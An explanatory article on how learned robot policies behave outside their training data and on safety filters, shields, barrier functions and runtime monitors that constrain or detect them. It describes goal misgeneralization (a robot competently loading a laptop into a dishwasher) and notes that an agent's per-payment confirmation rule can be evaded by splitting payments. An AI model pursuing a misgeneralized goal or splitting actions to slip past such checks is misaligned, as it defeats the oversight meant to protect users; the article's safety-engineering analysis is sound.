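# Limiting and detecting what learned policies do outside their training data

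## Why learned policies meet situations they were not trained for

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is a function that maps what a system observes, such as camera images, to what it does next, such as a movement. Engineers used to write policies by hand. Now they often train a neural network to imitate examples of good behaviour or to maximise a score that rewards it, and the result is called a learned policy. The examples cover some situations well, others sparsely and most not at all. A learned policy still outputs an action in situations the examples don't cover, but its training gives little indication of what that action will be. Researchers in robotics, autonomous driving and AI safety have proposed several ways to limit such behaviour or detect it in time, and they disagree about which of them work.

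A kitchen robot can learn to clear tables from human operators, who steer its arm by remote control through a few thousand clearings in a few dozen homes while the robot records its camera images and their commands. An algorithm then fits a policy to these pairs of observation and action. This is imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's next action. The training distribution is the range of situations the data came from and how often each occurs. In this example, it consists mostly of wooden tables in daylight, with plates, mugs and cutlery on them. A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is very unlikely under the training distribution or absent from it, as a glass table at night with a cat asleep on it would be here.

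Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has no agreed definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and they classify the problems by cause. In a covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency, but the right response to each input stays the same. For example, a robot trained on tables in daylight may have to work at night, but a dirty plate still belongs in the dishwasher. In a concept shift, the right response itself changes, as when a household hand-washes pans that every training home put in the dishwasher. A policy can also fail without any shift, because a finite set of demonstrations may include only one or two examples of a rare case, such as a wine glass standing inside a bowl.

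### The world changes, and so does the robot's path through it

Every home has different objects in different places, so Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which announces a general-purpose robot policy, ranks generalization above dexterity as the biggest challenge in robotics. Policies have improved at generalizing, and can sometimes succeed in unfamiliar situations. The company's later *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that performs some tasks absent from its training data, such as using new kitchen appliances.

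Policies often meet situations outside their training data, and the change can be small. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, tested a version of π0.5 that had scored 95% at picking up and placing objects in the workspace where engineers had tuned it. After the researchers moved the robot's base, the policy succeeded in 10 of 30 trials with familiar objects, and nearly all of those successes came when the object happened to be in an area the tuning data covered. With a new object, it succeeded in 2 of 30 trials. All the failures were missed grasps.

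The other source of novelty is the policy itself. Suppose the kitchen robot's gripper closes two centimetres to the left of where an operator would have closed it, and the mug tips over. No operator ever tipped a mug in the demonstrations, so the next camera image shows something the policy was not trained on. Its next action is a poorer guess and may push the mug off the table. This is also a covariate shift, but the policy caused it, and it can happen even when the kitchen is unchanged.

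Ordinary statistical learning theory assumes that a model's test inputs come from the same source as its training inputs, whatever the model predicted earlier. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption, and proved that the cost of imitating badly can grow with the square of the task's length. The argument is short. Let a task have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's error rate: how often its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The chance that the policy departs from the expert somewhere in the run is then at most Tε. Once it has departed, the worst that can happen is a cost of 1 at every step, or T in all. Multiplying the two gives

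J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π\*) the expert's.

If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, which is ten seconds for a robot that picks ten actions a second, the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If errors did not compound, each wrong action would spoil only one step, and the extra cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40, but raises the cost without compounding only to 0.2.

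A bound of 10 is a worst case, and the value is lower for many tasks, but the bound does not come merely from a loose derivation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes, which gives about 4.7 for these same numbers.

### Correcting the policy where it goes

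Ross and colleagues also introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which became the standard remedy. Training begins with ordinary demonstrations. The partly trained policy then clears tables on its own, and the expert provides the correct action for each state it reaches, including those with tipped mugs. The algorithm adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones, trains the next policy on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. The data come to cover the states the policy reaches as well as those the expert would have visited.

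With enough rounds, DAgger's extra cost is at most about uTε, where T is the length of the task, ε is the error of the best single policy on the states visited across all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert can right a tipped mug in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the mug has shattered and the expert can't recover, u may be close to T, and DAgger loses its advantage over plain cloning.

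Several current robot systems use a human-gated variant, in which a person watches and steps in. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), a clothes-folding system, the operator takes full control when the robot enters an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state, guides it back, and releases it. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for desktop manipulation, keeps only corrections from episodes that end in success. The method does help. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), success at inserting bread, hanging a cup and pushing a ball rose over successive rounds, while the amount of human steering fell or stayed about level. However, the corrections cover only mistakes the policy made where somebody was watching, so they help much less with unfamiliar situations, such as a glass table in another home.

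### What later theory changed

The T²ε bound was long the main argument for interactive correction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakened that argument considerably by directly analysing the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, which the older argument could bound only by adding up T separate error rates. Language-model training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is larger the less probability the policy gave to the expert's actual choice. When a policy is trained with this loss, its chance of departing from the expert during a run falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations and does not grow with the length of the task. The extra cost grows linearly with length if every step carries a cost, but does not grow with length if the total is capped, for instance because the only outcome that counts is whether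 the table ends up clear.

These results assume an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, a policy that uses one set of parameters throughout the task, and a class of candidate policies that contains the expert. Foster and colleagues proved that under these conditions no interactive method can beat plain cloning in general. When the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations required can again grow with the square of the task's length. The assumption that the class contains the expert fits robots least well. A person clearing a table remembers which cupboard was full, but many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, so they cannot reproduce behaviour that depends on memory.

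The argument above requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. This is feasible when the action is a word or a button press, but not when it is continuous, such as a joint angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come arbitrarily close to a smooth expert and still match it exactly with probability zero. The paper also proves that the small remaining error can grow exponentially.

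A learned policy's errors can grow exponentially even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances to the system die out by themselves. In some such problems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone has a worst-case error on the order of 1.05^H times its training error, where H is the number of steps, until the error reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The proof uses two possible systems and a learner with too little data to know which one it is in. The expert's way of steering either system destabilises the other, so a learner that copies the expert faithfully risks amplifying its own errors. In a simulation of one such system, a controller that sent no commands eventually strayed less than any of the learned policies.

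It is unclear how often real robots resemble this construction. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and found that error did not grow with task length. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify three ways to avoid the worst case: demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states, policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise from random values (diffusion policies), and action chunking, where the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before taking a new observation. If the system itself is unstable, like a tray balanced on one hand, a more sophisticated policy or algorithm does not remove the worst case, and the learner needs interaction or better-spread data.

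Chunking is now nearly universal in large robot-learning projects, and recent experiments show that compounding error is only part of the reason it helps. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks. The success rate was 68.9% for a policy that chose one action at a time, 89.2% for one that executed chunks, and 94.0% for one that chose single actions from a slightly out-of-date observation. Their explanation is partly that the older observation comes from a moment when the run had drifted less from the demonstrations, and partly that human demonstrators pause and hesitate in ways that the current image alone does not predict.

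Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tried to separate the two effects on a simulated furniture-assembly task. Compounding error mattered a lot with 100 demonstrations but fairly little with 200 or more. They then ran three rounds of human-gated DAgger with 40 corrections each. The corrections fixed basic errors such as missed insertions. But when the demonstrator's behaviour had depended on memory, robots still repeatedly lined up the table leg without inserting it, because the corrections depended on memory in the same way as the original data. More corrections of the same kind would probably not have helped.

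### Three ways of going wrong

That endless lining-up is a different kind of failure from a flailing arm, and detecting it requires a different approach. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into these two kinds. In erratic action, the policy's plans contradict each other from one moment to the next. The kitchen robot, for example, reaches for the mug, swerves to the plate, then swerves back and knocks over both. This can do damage within a second, but it is visible in the motion itself. In confident action without progress, each movement is consistent with the last, but the task doesn't advance. The robot stalls, drifts away, or presses a plate steadily against a full rack. Detecting this takes longer and requires some knowledge of the task.

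A policy may also pursue the wrong goal competently. If everything on the table in every training home belonged in the dishwasher, a robot meant to "clear away the dirty dishes" could instead learn to "put whatever is on the table in the machine", because both goals fit the data equally well. In a new home, it would then skilfully load a laptop into the dishwasher. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrates the effect in simple video games and distinguishes it from a loss of capability. The paper argues that it may be more dangerous, because a competent system can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one causes accidents.

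Current robot models often fail in ways that look competent. Kwon and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions. They gave the models 74 instructions outside their tuning data and labelled every instruction on which a model failed.

| What went wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a relative description ("the middle bowl") | 47% | 50% |
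| Took the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Right target, but moved too far, too little or with the wrong force | 23% | 22% |
| Finished the first step and abandoned the second | 5% | 7% |

For both models, the robot went for the wrong target in 72% of the failing instructions. One annotator assigned all the labels. The instructions were new but the scenes were not, so the shares could differ in an unfamiliar kitchen. Misreading "the middle bowl" is also a milder fault than pursuing the same wrong goal across tasks. Still, a supervisor who looked only for jerky motion would have little reason to step in during these failures.

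### What a method can claim

Researchers can claim that a method for handling these failures prevents certain outcomes, gives warning, or makes good behaviour likely. Each claim needs its own evidence, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one to defend another.

A claim of prevention, such as "The arm never moves faster than 25 centimetres a second while a person is within reach", holds under stated assumptions, and a single counterexample that meets those assumptions refutes it. A claim that an alarm gives warning depends on how many failures the alarm misses, how often it sounds for nothing, and how much time it leaves. An alarm can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Agia and colleagues prove a ceiling on false alarms for runs that resemble past successes, but that ceiling does not limit missed failures. A claim that good behaviour is likely describes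 an average over some range of situations, so a robot that clears 98% of tables without breakage could do anything on the other 2%. DAgger's guarantee and every success rate in this section are claims of this type.

The strictest requirement is an inspectable boundary, which is a limit on behaviour that a person can state in advance, check against how the system is built, and see violated if it fails. "Handles crockery gently" is too vague to qualify. A record of 10,000 clearings without an injury is good evidence but sets no limit. A circuit that caps the current to the arm's motors qualifies, since an electrician can read the rating and measure the current. The speed limit near people only partly qualifies. Anyone can state it, and a bystander with a stopwatch could see it broken, but checking it against the design means checking the part that detects people, which may itself be a learned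 model.

Researchers have taken four broad positions on how to limit what a learned policy does outside its training data, or how to do without such limits. Some use a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state. Others rely on a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm in unfamiliar situations so that a fallback, such as a safe stop or a human, can take control. A third group builds behaviour from skills, which are policies for single subtasks with stated conditions for starting and ending, so that engineers can check each one separately. A fourth group tries to make the policy itself better at handling new situations, through broader data and training. The groups disagree about whether a monitor can recognise a failure unlike any previous one, whether error rates measured in one set of homes hold in others, whether a filter's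 proof still holds when a learned vision system locates the people, and whether a robot told to fetch the middle bowl will fetch that bowl.

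## Enforcing limits from outside the policy

Control engineers, and computer scientists who prove properties of software mathematically, propose putting a safety filter between the learned policy and the motors, and verifying that much smaller component instead of the policy. If the proof covers every action the policy could propose, the limit holds at a glass table at night as well as in the training homes. Nobody has to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar or predict what the policy will do in it.

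Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives two practical reasons for it: verifying the filter gets no harder as the policy grows, because the proof treats the policy as an arbitrary source of commands, and engineers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof. These advantages matter most where testing can't show that a policy is reliable enough. Any failure that would make a commercial aircraft unsafe must occur less than about once per billion flight hours, and no developer can fly a neural network for billions of hours before releasing it.

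### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, summarizes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly, and also have a fast program that they can't verify. They let the fast program reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. A simple check then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final output is always correct,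 no matter what does the first sort, even a person working by hand.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution lets the system execute a doubtful command as long as the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. The Boeing 777 uses a version of this arrangement. Its normal flight-control software is complex, but its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers understood well after more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

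A Simplex system combines an advanced controller (here, the learned policy) with a baseline controller and a decision module. The baseline controller is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in a known set. At each step, the decision module predicts the state that the policy's proposed command would lead to. If the baseline controller could keep the system safe indefinitely starting from that state, the module lets the command through. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over. Designers also decide when the policy regains control, which may be as soon as its commands pass the test again, or only after the baseline controller has finished a recovery manoeuvre.

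The test has to be whether the system can still recover, because a violation can become unavoidable before any rule is broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller can obey the rules from then on. The switch has to happen before the system leaves the safe set.

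In May 2016, a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), saved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g while flying an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted that it was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the terrain. The unverified controller in this case was a human, but the system would have worked the same way if a neural network had been flying.

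### A car that has to stop

Suppose a learned policy is driving a car at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The rule is that the car must not touch the lorry, and the fallback is full braking. The engineers assume that the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds, during which the car holds its speed. The distance needed to stop is then

D(v) = vτ + v²/(2b),

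where v is the speed, τ the delay and b the braking deceleration. At 20 m/s, the car covers 10 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking, or about 43 metres in all.

In this example, the filter checks the policy's proposed action every 0.1 seconds. It calculates what the car's position and speed would be at the next check if the car took that action, and permits the action if the remaining distance would still be at least D(v).

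| Distance to lorry | Proposed action | Distance at next check | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 58.0 m | 44.1 m | Permitted |
| 46 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 44.0 m | 44.1 m | Refused |
| 46 m | Hold speed | 44.0 m | 43.3 m | Permitted |
| 45 m | Hold speed | 43.0 m | 43.3 m | Refused |

The filter applies the brakes when the car is 45 metres from the lorry, and the car stops 1.7 metres short of it. A filter that checked only whether the car would be touching the lorry at the next step would not brake until the car was about 2 metres away.

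The calculation doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, but its proof of safety holds only if the car can brake as hard as the filter assumes. If ice cuts the deceleration to 2 m/s², the car needs 10 + 400/4 = 110 metres to stop. A filter that still assumes 6 m/s² lets the car come within about 43 metres of the lorry at full speed. Even if the car then brakes as hard as the ice allows, it hits the lorry at about 16 m/s, or 59 km/h.

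Engineers could assume a braking deceleration of 2 m/s² on every road. The guarantee would then cover ice, but the filter would start braking 110 metres from the lorry on dry roads too. At 43 metres, it would allow only about 12 m/s, though a car with normal brakes could safely travel at 20 m/s.

### Shielding

The car's safe set has a simple formula, but many rules don't lead to one, especially rules about the order and timing of actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to automatically compute a filter for such rules, which they call a shield, provided a finite number of states can describe the situation.

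One example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve with the goal of saving energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. When the valve is open, it lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, while users draw off 0 to 1 litres a second.

The engineers first write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "at the next step". Software translates the rule into an automaton, a set of states and the transitions between them. This automaton records the history the rule depends on, such as how long ago the valve moved, and enters an error state when the controller breaks the rule. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes everything the tank might do.

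Together the two automata define a game between the environment and the controller. On each turn, the environment can make any move the abstraction allows, and the controller then picks an action. An algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the error states, which it marks as lost. It then marks every state where some move by the environment leaves the controller with only lost states to go to, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states are the winning region. In each state, the shield allows exactly the actions that lead to a state in this region.

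The tank's game has 602 states. In the solution, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nobody draws water. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it stops the inflow for at least three seconds. Both thresholds came from solving the game; the engineers didn't write them into the rule.

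A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement works even with a finished policy that wasn't designed for a shield. During training, however, it can leave the policy dependent on the shield. If the algorithm rewards an unsafe proposal according to how well the shield's substitute worked, training doesn't discourage such proposals. Penalising them helps but doesn't guarantee that they disappear. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, with or without the penalty.

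The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, allowing the action could lead to a violation that no later choice could rule out. The safety guarantee holds only while the real environment stays within the abstraction. For example, if the tank starts leaking 2 litres a second, it can run dry even though the shield is working as designed.

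*AgentSpec* (2025) is a small programming language for enforcing rules on software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code or operating other programs. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might require the user's confirmation (the response) whenever the agent makes a payment (the event) above a set amount (the condition). The language has been implemented for agents that run code, control robots or drive vehicles. Such a rule is easy to read and test, so it comes close to an inspectable boundary. However, the example rule checks each payment separately, so ten payments just below the threshold would all go through. A shield avoids this weakness by calculating ahead, which requires a model of what the agent's actions lead to. Such a model is easy to write for a tank but very hard to write for an agent with access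 to the internet.

### Reachability and barrier functions

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so a finite game can only approximate them. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability handles continuous states directly. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the lorry, with negative values meaning that the system has broken the rule. The value function is

V(x) = max over control strategies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of g(x(t)) ], starting from x(0) = x.

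V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does as well as possible from now on. If wind or other drivers can interfere, the calculation also assumes the worst they could do. The states where V(x) is at least zero form the largest safe set any controller could achieve. For the car, the best strategy is full braking, so V is the distance left after stopping, d − D(v). At 60 metres and 20 m/s, V is 16.7 metres.

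Most systems have no such formula, so engineers have to solve a partial differential equation numerically. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid over the car's position and speed has 10,000 points, while one for a simplified aircraft model with eight variables has 10¹⁶.

Control barrier functions avoid calculating V. Engineers instead look for any function h that is negative wherever the system breaks the rule, and for which some available action always satisfies the barrier condition

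dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, the condition lets it fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decline also approaches zero, and at h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts with a positive margin never reaches a negative one.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

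choose the action u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits of the motors.

If the policy's action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter selects the closest action that does. For most vehicles and robots, finding that action is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

To apply this to the car, leave out the braking delay and let h = d − v²/(2b). The barrier condition becomes an upper limit on the acceleration a:

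a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With b = 6 m/s², α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the policy may accelerate at up to 4 m/s² when the lorry is 100 metres away. At 73 metres it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 60 metres it has to brake at 2 m/s² or more, so if it proposes to hold its speed, the filter brakes at 2 m/s² instead. The required braking reaches 6 m/s² at 33 metres and never exceeds what the brakes can do. A Simplex switch would do nothing until 33 metres and then brake at full force. A larger α makes the barrier filter act later and more abruptly.

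Finding a suitable h is difficult when the motors have limited power. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by simulating the fallback in flight. They use the smallest margin that would occur if the fallback took over now, and count it as negative if the fallback would not reach a state known to be safe. Their filter mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's instead of solving an optimisation problem. It gives the fallback more weight as the margin shrinks and full control when the margin reaches zero.

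In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested the filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The pilot tried to break the limits in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The filter kept the aircraft out of the forbidden airspace and, in the altitude tests, between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It never commanded more than the acceleration limit of 4 g, but the aircraft exceeded that limit by fractions of a g because its actuators behave in more complex ways than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues consider these overshoots minor, and for the pilot they were, but they show that a guarantee proved for the model can fail on the aircraft.

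### Results with learned controllers

The pilot in those flights was human, and engineers had designed the fallback turn by hand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which both controllers can be unverified, including neural networks. The system verifies each plan as it comes up instead of verifying the baseline controller in advance.

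At every step, the advanced controller proposes an action, and the baseline controller adds a sequence of actions that should bring the system to safety. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan stays within the rules and ends in a permanently safe state, the module stores it and executes its first action. Otherwise, or if the calculation takes too long, the module discards the plan and continues with the last stored one. The system is safe by induction, because it starts with a safe plan and only replaces it with another safe plan. It therefore stays safe even when the advanced controller proposes bad actions, though it may become less useful.

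In Mehmood and colleagues' main case study, simulated F-16s start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards its centre. They must stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The advanced controller sends each one straight across, which would make them collide. The baseline controller is a set of neural networks that compress the very large lookup table of an existing collision-avoidance system. Most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft.

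| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With 15 aircraft, the system has 240 state variables, far too many for a grid. The aircraft flew a kind of roundabout that nobody had programmed. These are strong results for a controller made of two unreliable parts. However, the decision module checked its plans against the same model that simulated the aircraft, so its predictions were as good as they could be. In a separate study with simulated ground robots, the researchers added sensor noise and small disturbances and had the module calculate every position the robots might reach. This took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots. They acknowledge that this calculation is still intractable for large nonlinear systems, which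 include the 15 aircraft.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) deals with a machine whose dynamics are not fully known. The policy learns by trial and error, and the system uses the same experience to train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The shield uses this model to estimate the probability that, after the policy's action, a simple backup controller could return the machine to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps without breaking a rule on the way. It permits the action only if that probability is high enough.

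The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. Each step has a small allowance for failure, and the chance of any violation during a run is at most the sum of these allowances. For example, an allowance of 0.001% per step keeps the chance of a violation over 1,000 steps to at most 1%. In tests on a range of control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, the method recorded no violations and earned more reward than the other safe-learning methods tested.

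The method still requires some knowledge of the dynamics. It assumes a working backup controller and a region where that controller provably keeps the machine safe, and someone has to know the machine fairly well to supply them. The guarantee also depends on the model's uncertainty estimates being accurate.

### What the guarantees assume

The proofs behind all these methods show that a system starting in a safe state will never break the written rule, provided several conditions hold. The filter must receive the true state, or one with known error bounds, and finish its calculations on time. Faults in the policy's software must not be able to corrupt the filter. The model must include everything the machine and its surroundings can do, and the fallback must work from every state in the safe set. The rule must also cover the harm it is meant to prevent. For a probabilistic guarantee like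 Goodall's, "never" becomes "with at most a stated probability".

Knowing the state is the hardest condition for a camera-based robot to meet. Suppose the car's vision system overestimates the distance to the lorry by 4 metres. The filter then brakes 4 metres too late, and the car hits the lorry at about 7 m/s, even on a dry road with perfect brakes. Such errors are most likely in unfamiliar scenes, where the filter is supposed to help most. Hobbs and colleagues note that a navigation fault could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers made it switch off when a component it depends on fails. Some recent filters use latent states, which are compressed descriptions that a learned model computes from sensor data, so their proofs also depend on that model.

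Wear and damage can also make the model wrong, as the ice and the leaking tank did. A machine with a failing motor no longer behaves as it did when the engineers verified its fallback.

A filter is also limited by the rule it enforces. One that enforces speed and force limits on the kitchen robot will still let it fetch the wrong bowl or load a laptop into the dishwasher, as long as it stays within those limits. Engineers could add a rule against putting electronics in water, but they would have to anticipate the problem, and the filter would have to recognise electronics. Filters work best against harms that people can list and sensors can measure, such as collisions, excessive force and entry into forbidden areas, and they do little about a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal.

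Finally, the system needs a fallback. A robot arm can usually stop. A car can pull over, though stopping in a motorway lane may be worse than driving on. An aeroplane has to keep flying. For a group of aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-intersecting circles until a human can intervene. The fallback also has to act quickly enough. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup-controller design methods for setting no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

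### Whether filters are too cautious

Critics object that a filter which prepares for the worst case makes a machine too cautious to be useful. A car that always drove as if the road were icy, or as if any pedestrian might step out, would hold up traffic. Excessive caution can also reduce safety, because people switch off systems that annoy them. In a study of Auto GCAS, one pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

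The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their list of requirements. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system can wait that long because engineers can predict an F-16's recovery accurately.

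Better calculation also reduces unnecessary caution. In the simulation with four aircraft, the neural networks alone kept them more than 5,000 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields interfere as little as possible for a given abstraction. A shield that blocks too much therefore needs a more precise abstraction, since a more permissive shield built on the same abstraction would allow some violations.

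More precise models have their own drawback. A car that measured the grip of the road could assume braking of 6 m/s² on dry asphalt and 2 m/s² on ice, and its filter would rarely restrict it unnecessarily. But the guarantee would then depend on the grip sensor, and a wrong reading on a patch of black ice would bring back the collision at 59 km/h. Giving up some certainty for speed may well be worthwhile, but the engineers should say openly that they have done so.

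Frequent interventions can also push the policy outside its training data, as when the filter stops the kitchen robot's arm halfway to a mug. The robot can then get stuck, safe but useless, while the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter blocks. Hobbs and colleagues therefore warn that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

The objection that a filter makes a machine too cautious is weak when the limit depends mainly on the machine's own physics, as with altitude, motor force or speed near a fixed obstacle. Engineers can measure these well, so the filter can intervene late. The objection is much stronger when the limit depends on what other people might do, because the worst case is then so bad that almost any movement looks dangerous. Designers can accept a slower machine, or they can assume that people will behave within certain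 bounds, in which case the limit holds only while people stay within those bounds.

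## Detecting unfamiliar situations and handing over control

A safety filter protects only against hazards that somebody anticipated, whereas runtime monitors are meant to work without a complete list. They raise an alarm when the situation, or the policy's behaviour, departs too far from normal. Engineers need a record of normal operation, which is easy to collect, and one response can cover many surprises. For example, the arm should stop whether it encounters a cat, a puddle of oil or a cracked plate.

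Failures are much harder to record than successes. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out that staging failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that there are too many kinds to label examples of each. Their detector, like most of those below, learns only from successful runs, sometimes as few as ten. It needs a score that rises before the harm is done.

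### Four ways to measure trouble

One such score comes from a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Training pulls their outputs together on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs nothing does, so they tend to diverge. The usual measure is the variance of their outputs,

s²(x) = (1/(M − 1)) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))²,

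where M is the number of networks, fᵢ(x) the output of network i and f̄(x) the average. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data and not from randomness in the world.

Suppose five networks predict how far from the table's edge the kitchen robot should close its gripper, and an alarm sounds when s exceeds 1 centimetre.

| Scene | Five predictions (cm) | s (cm) | Alarm | Correct position (cm) |
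|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in daylight | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 0.16 | No | 10 |
| Wine glass on a glass table | 4, 6, 9, 12, 14 | 4.1 | Yes | 10 |
| Two mugs, either of which can go first | 6, 6, 6, 14, 14 | 4.4 | Yes | 6 or 14 |
| Mug next to its reflection in a steel tray | 14.8, 14.9, 15.0, 15.1, 15.2 | 0.16 | No | 10 |

The ensemble works as intended on the mug in daylight and the wine glass. With two mugs it raises a false alarm, because the networks disagree about which of two good actions to take. Römer and colleagues argue that variance is therefore not very informative about policies trained on varied human demonstrations. The reflection is more worrying because the networks agree on a position that is 5 centimetres off. In every demonstration, the brightest mug-shaped patch was a mug, so all five networks learned to reach for it, and a hundred networks trained on the same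 demonstrations could do the same.

Ensembles are also expensive. The robot policy π0.5 has 3.6 billion parameters, so an ensemble of five would have 18 billion.

Random network distillation is cheaper. Engineers give a small network g random weights and never train it. They then train a second network f to reproduce g's outputs on familiar observations. For a new observation o, the score is the remaining error,

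s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖.

The outputs of g are arbitrary, but f can usually match them only on observations similar to its training data, so a large error indicates that the observation is unfamiliar.

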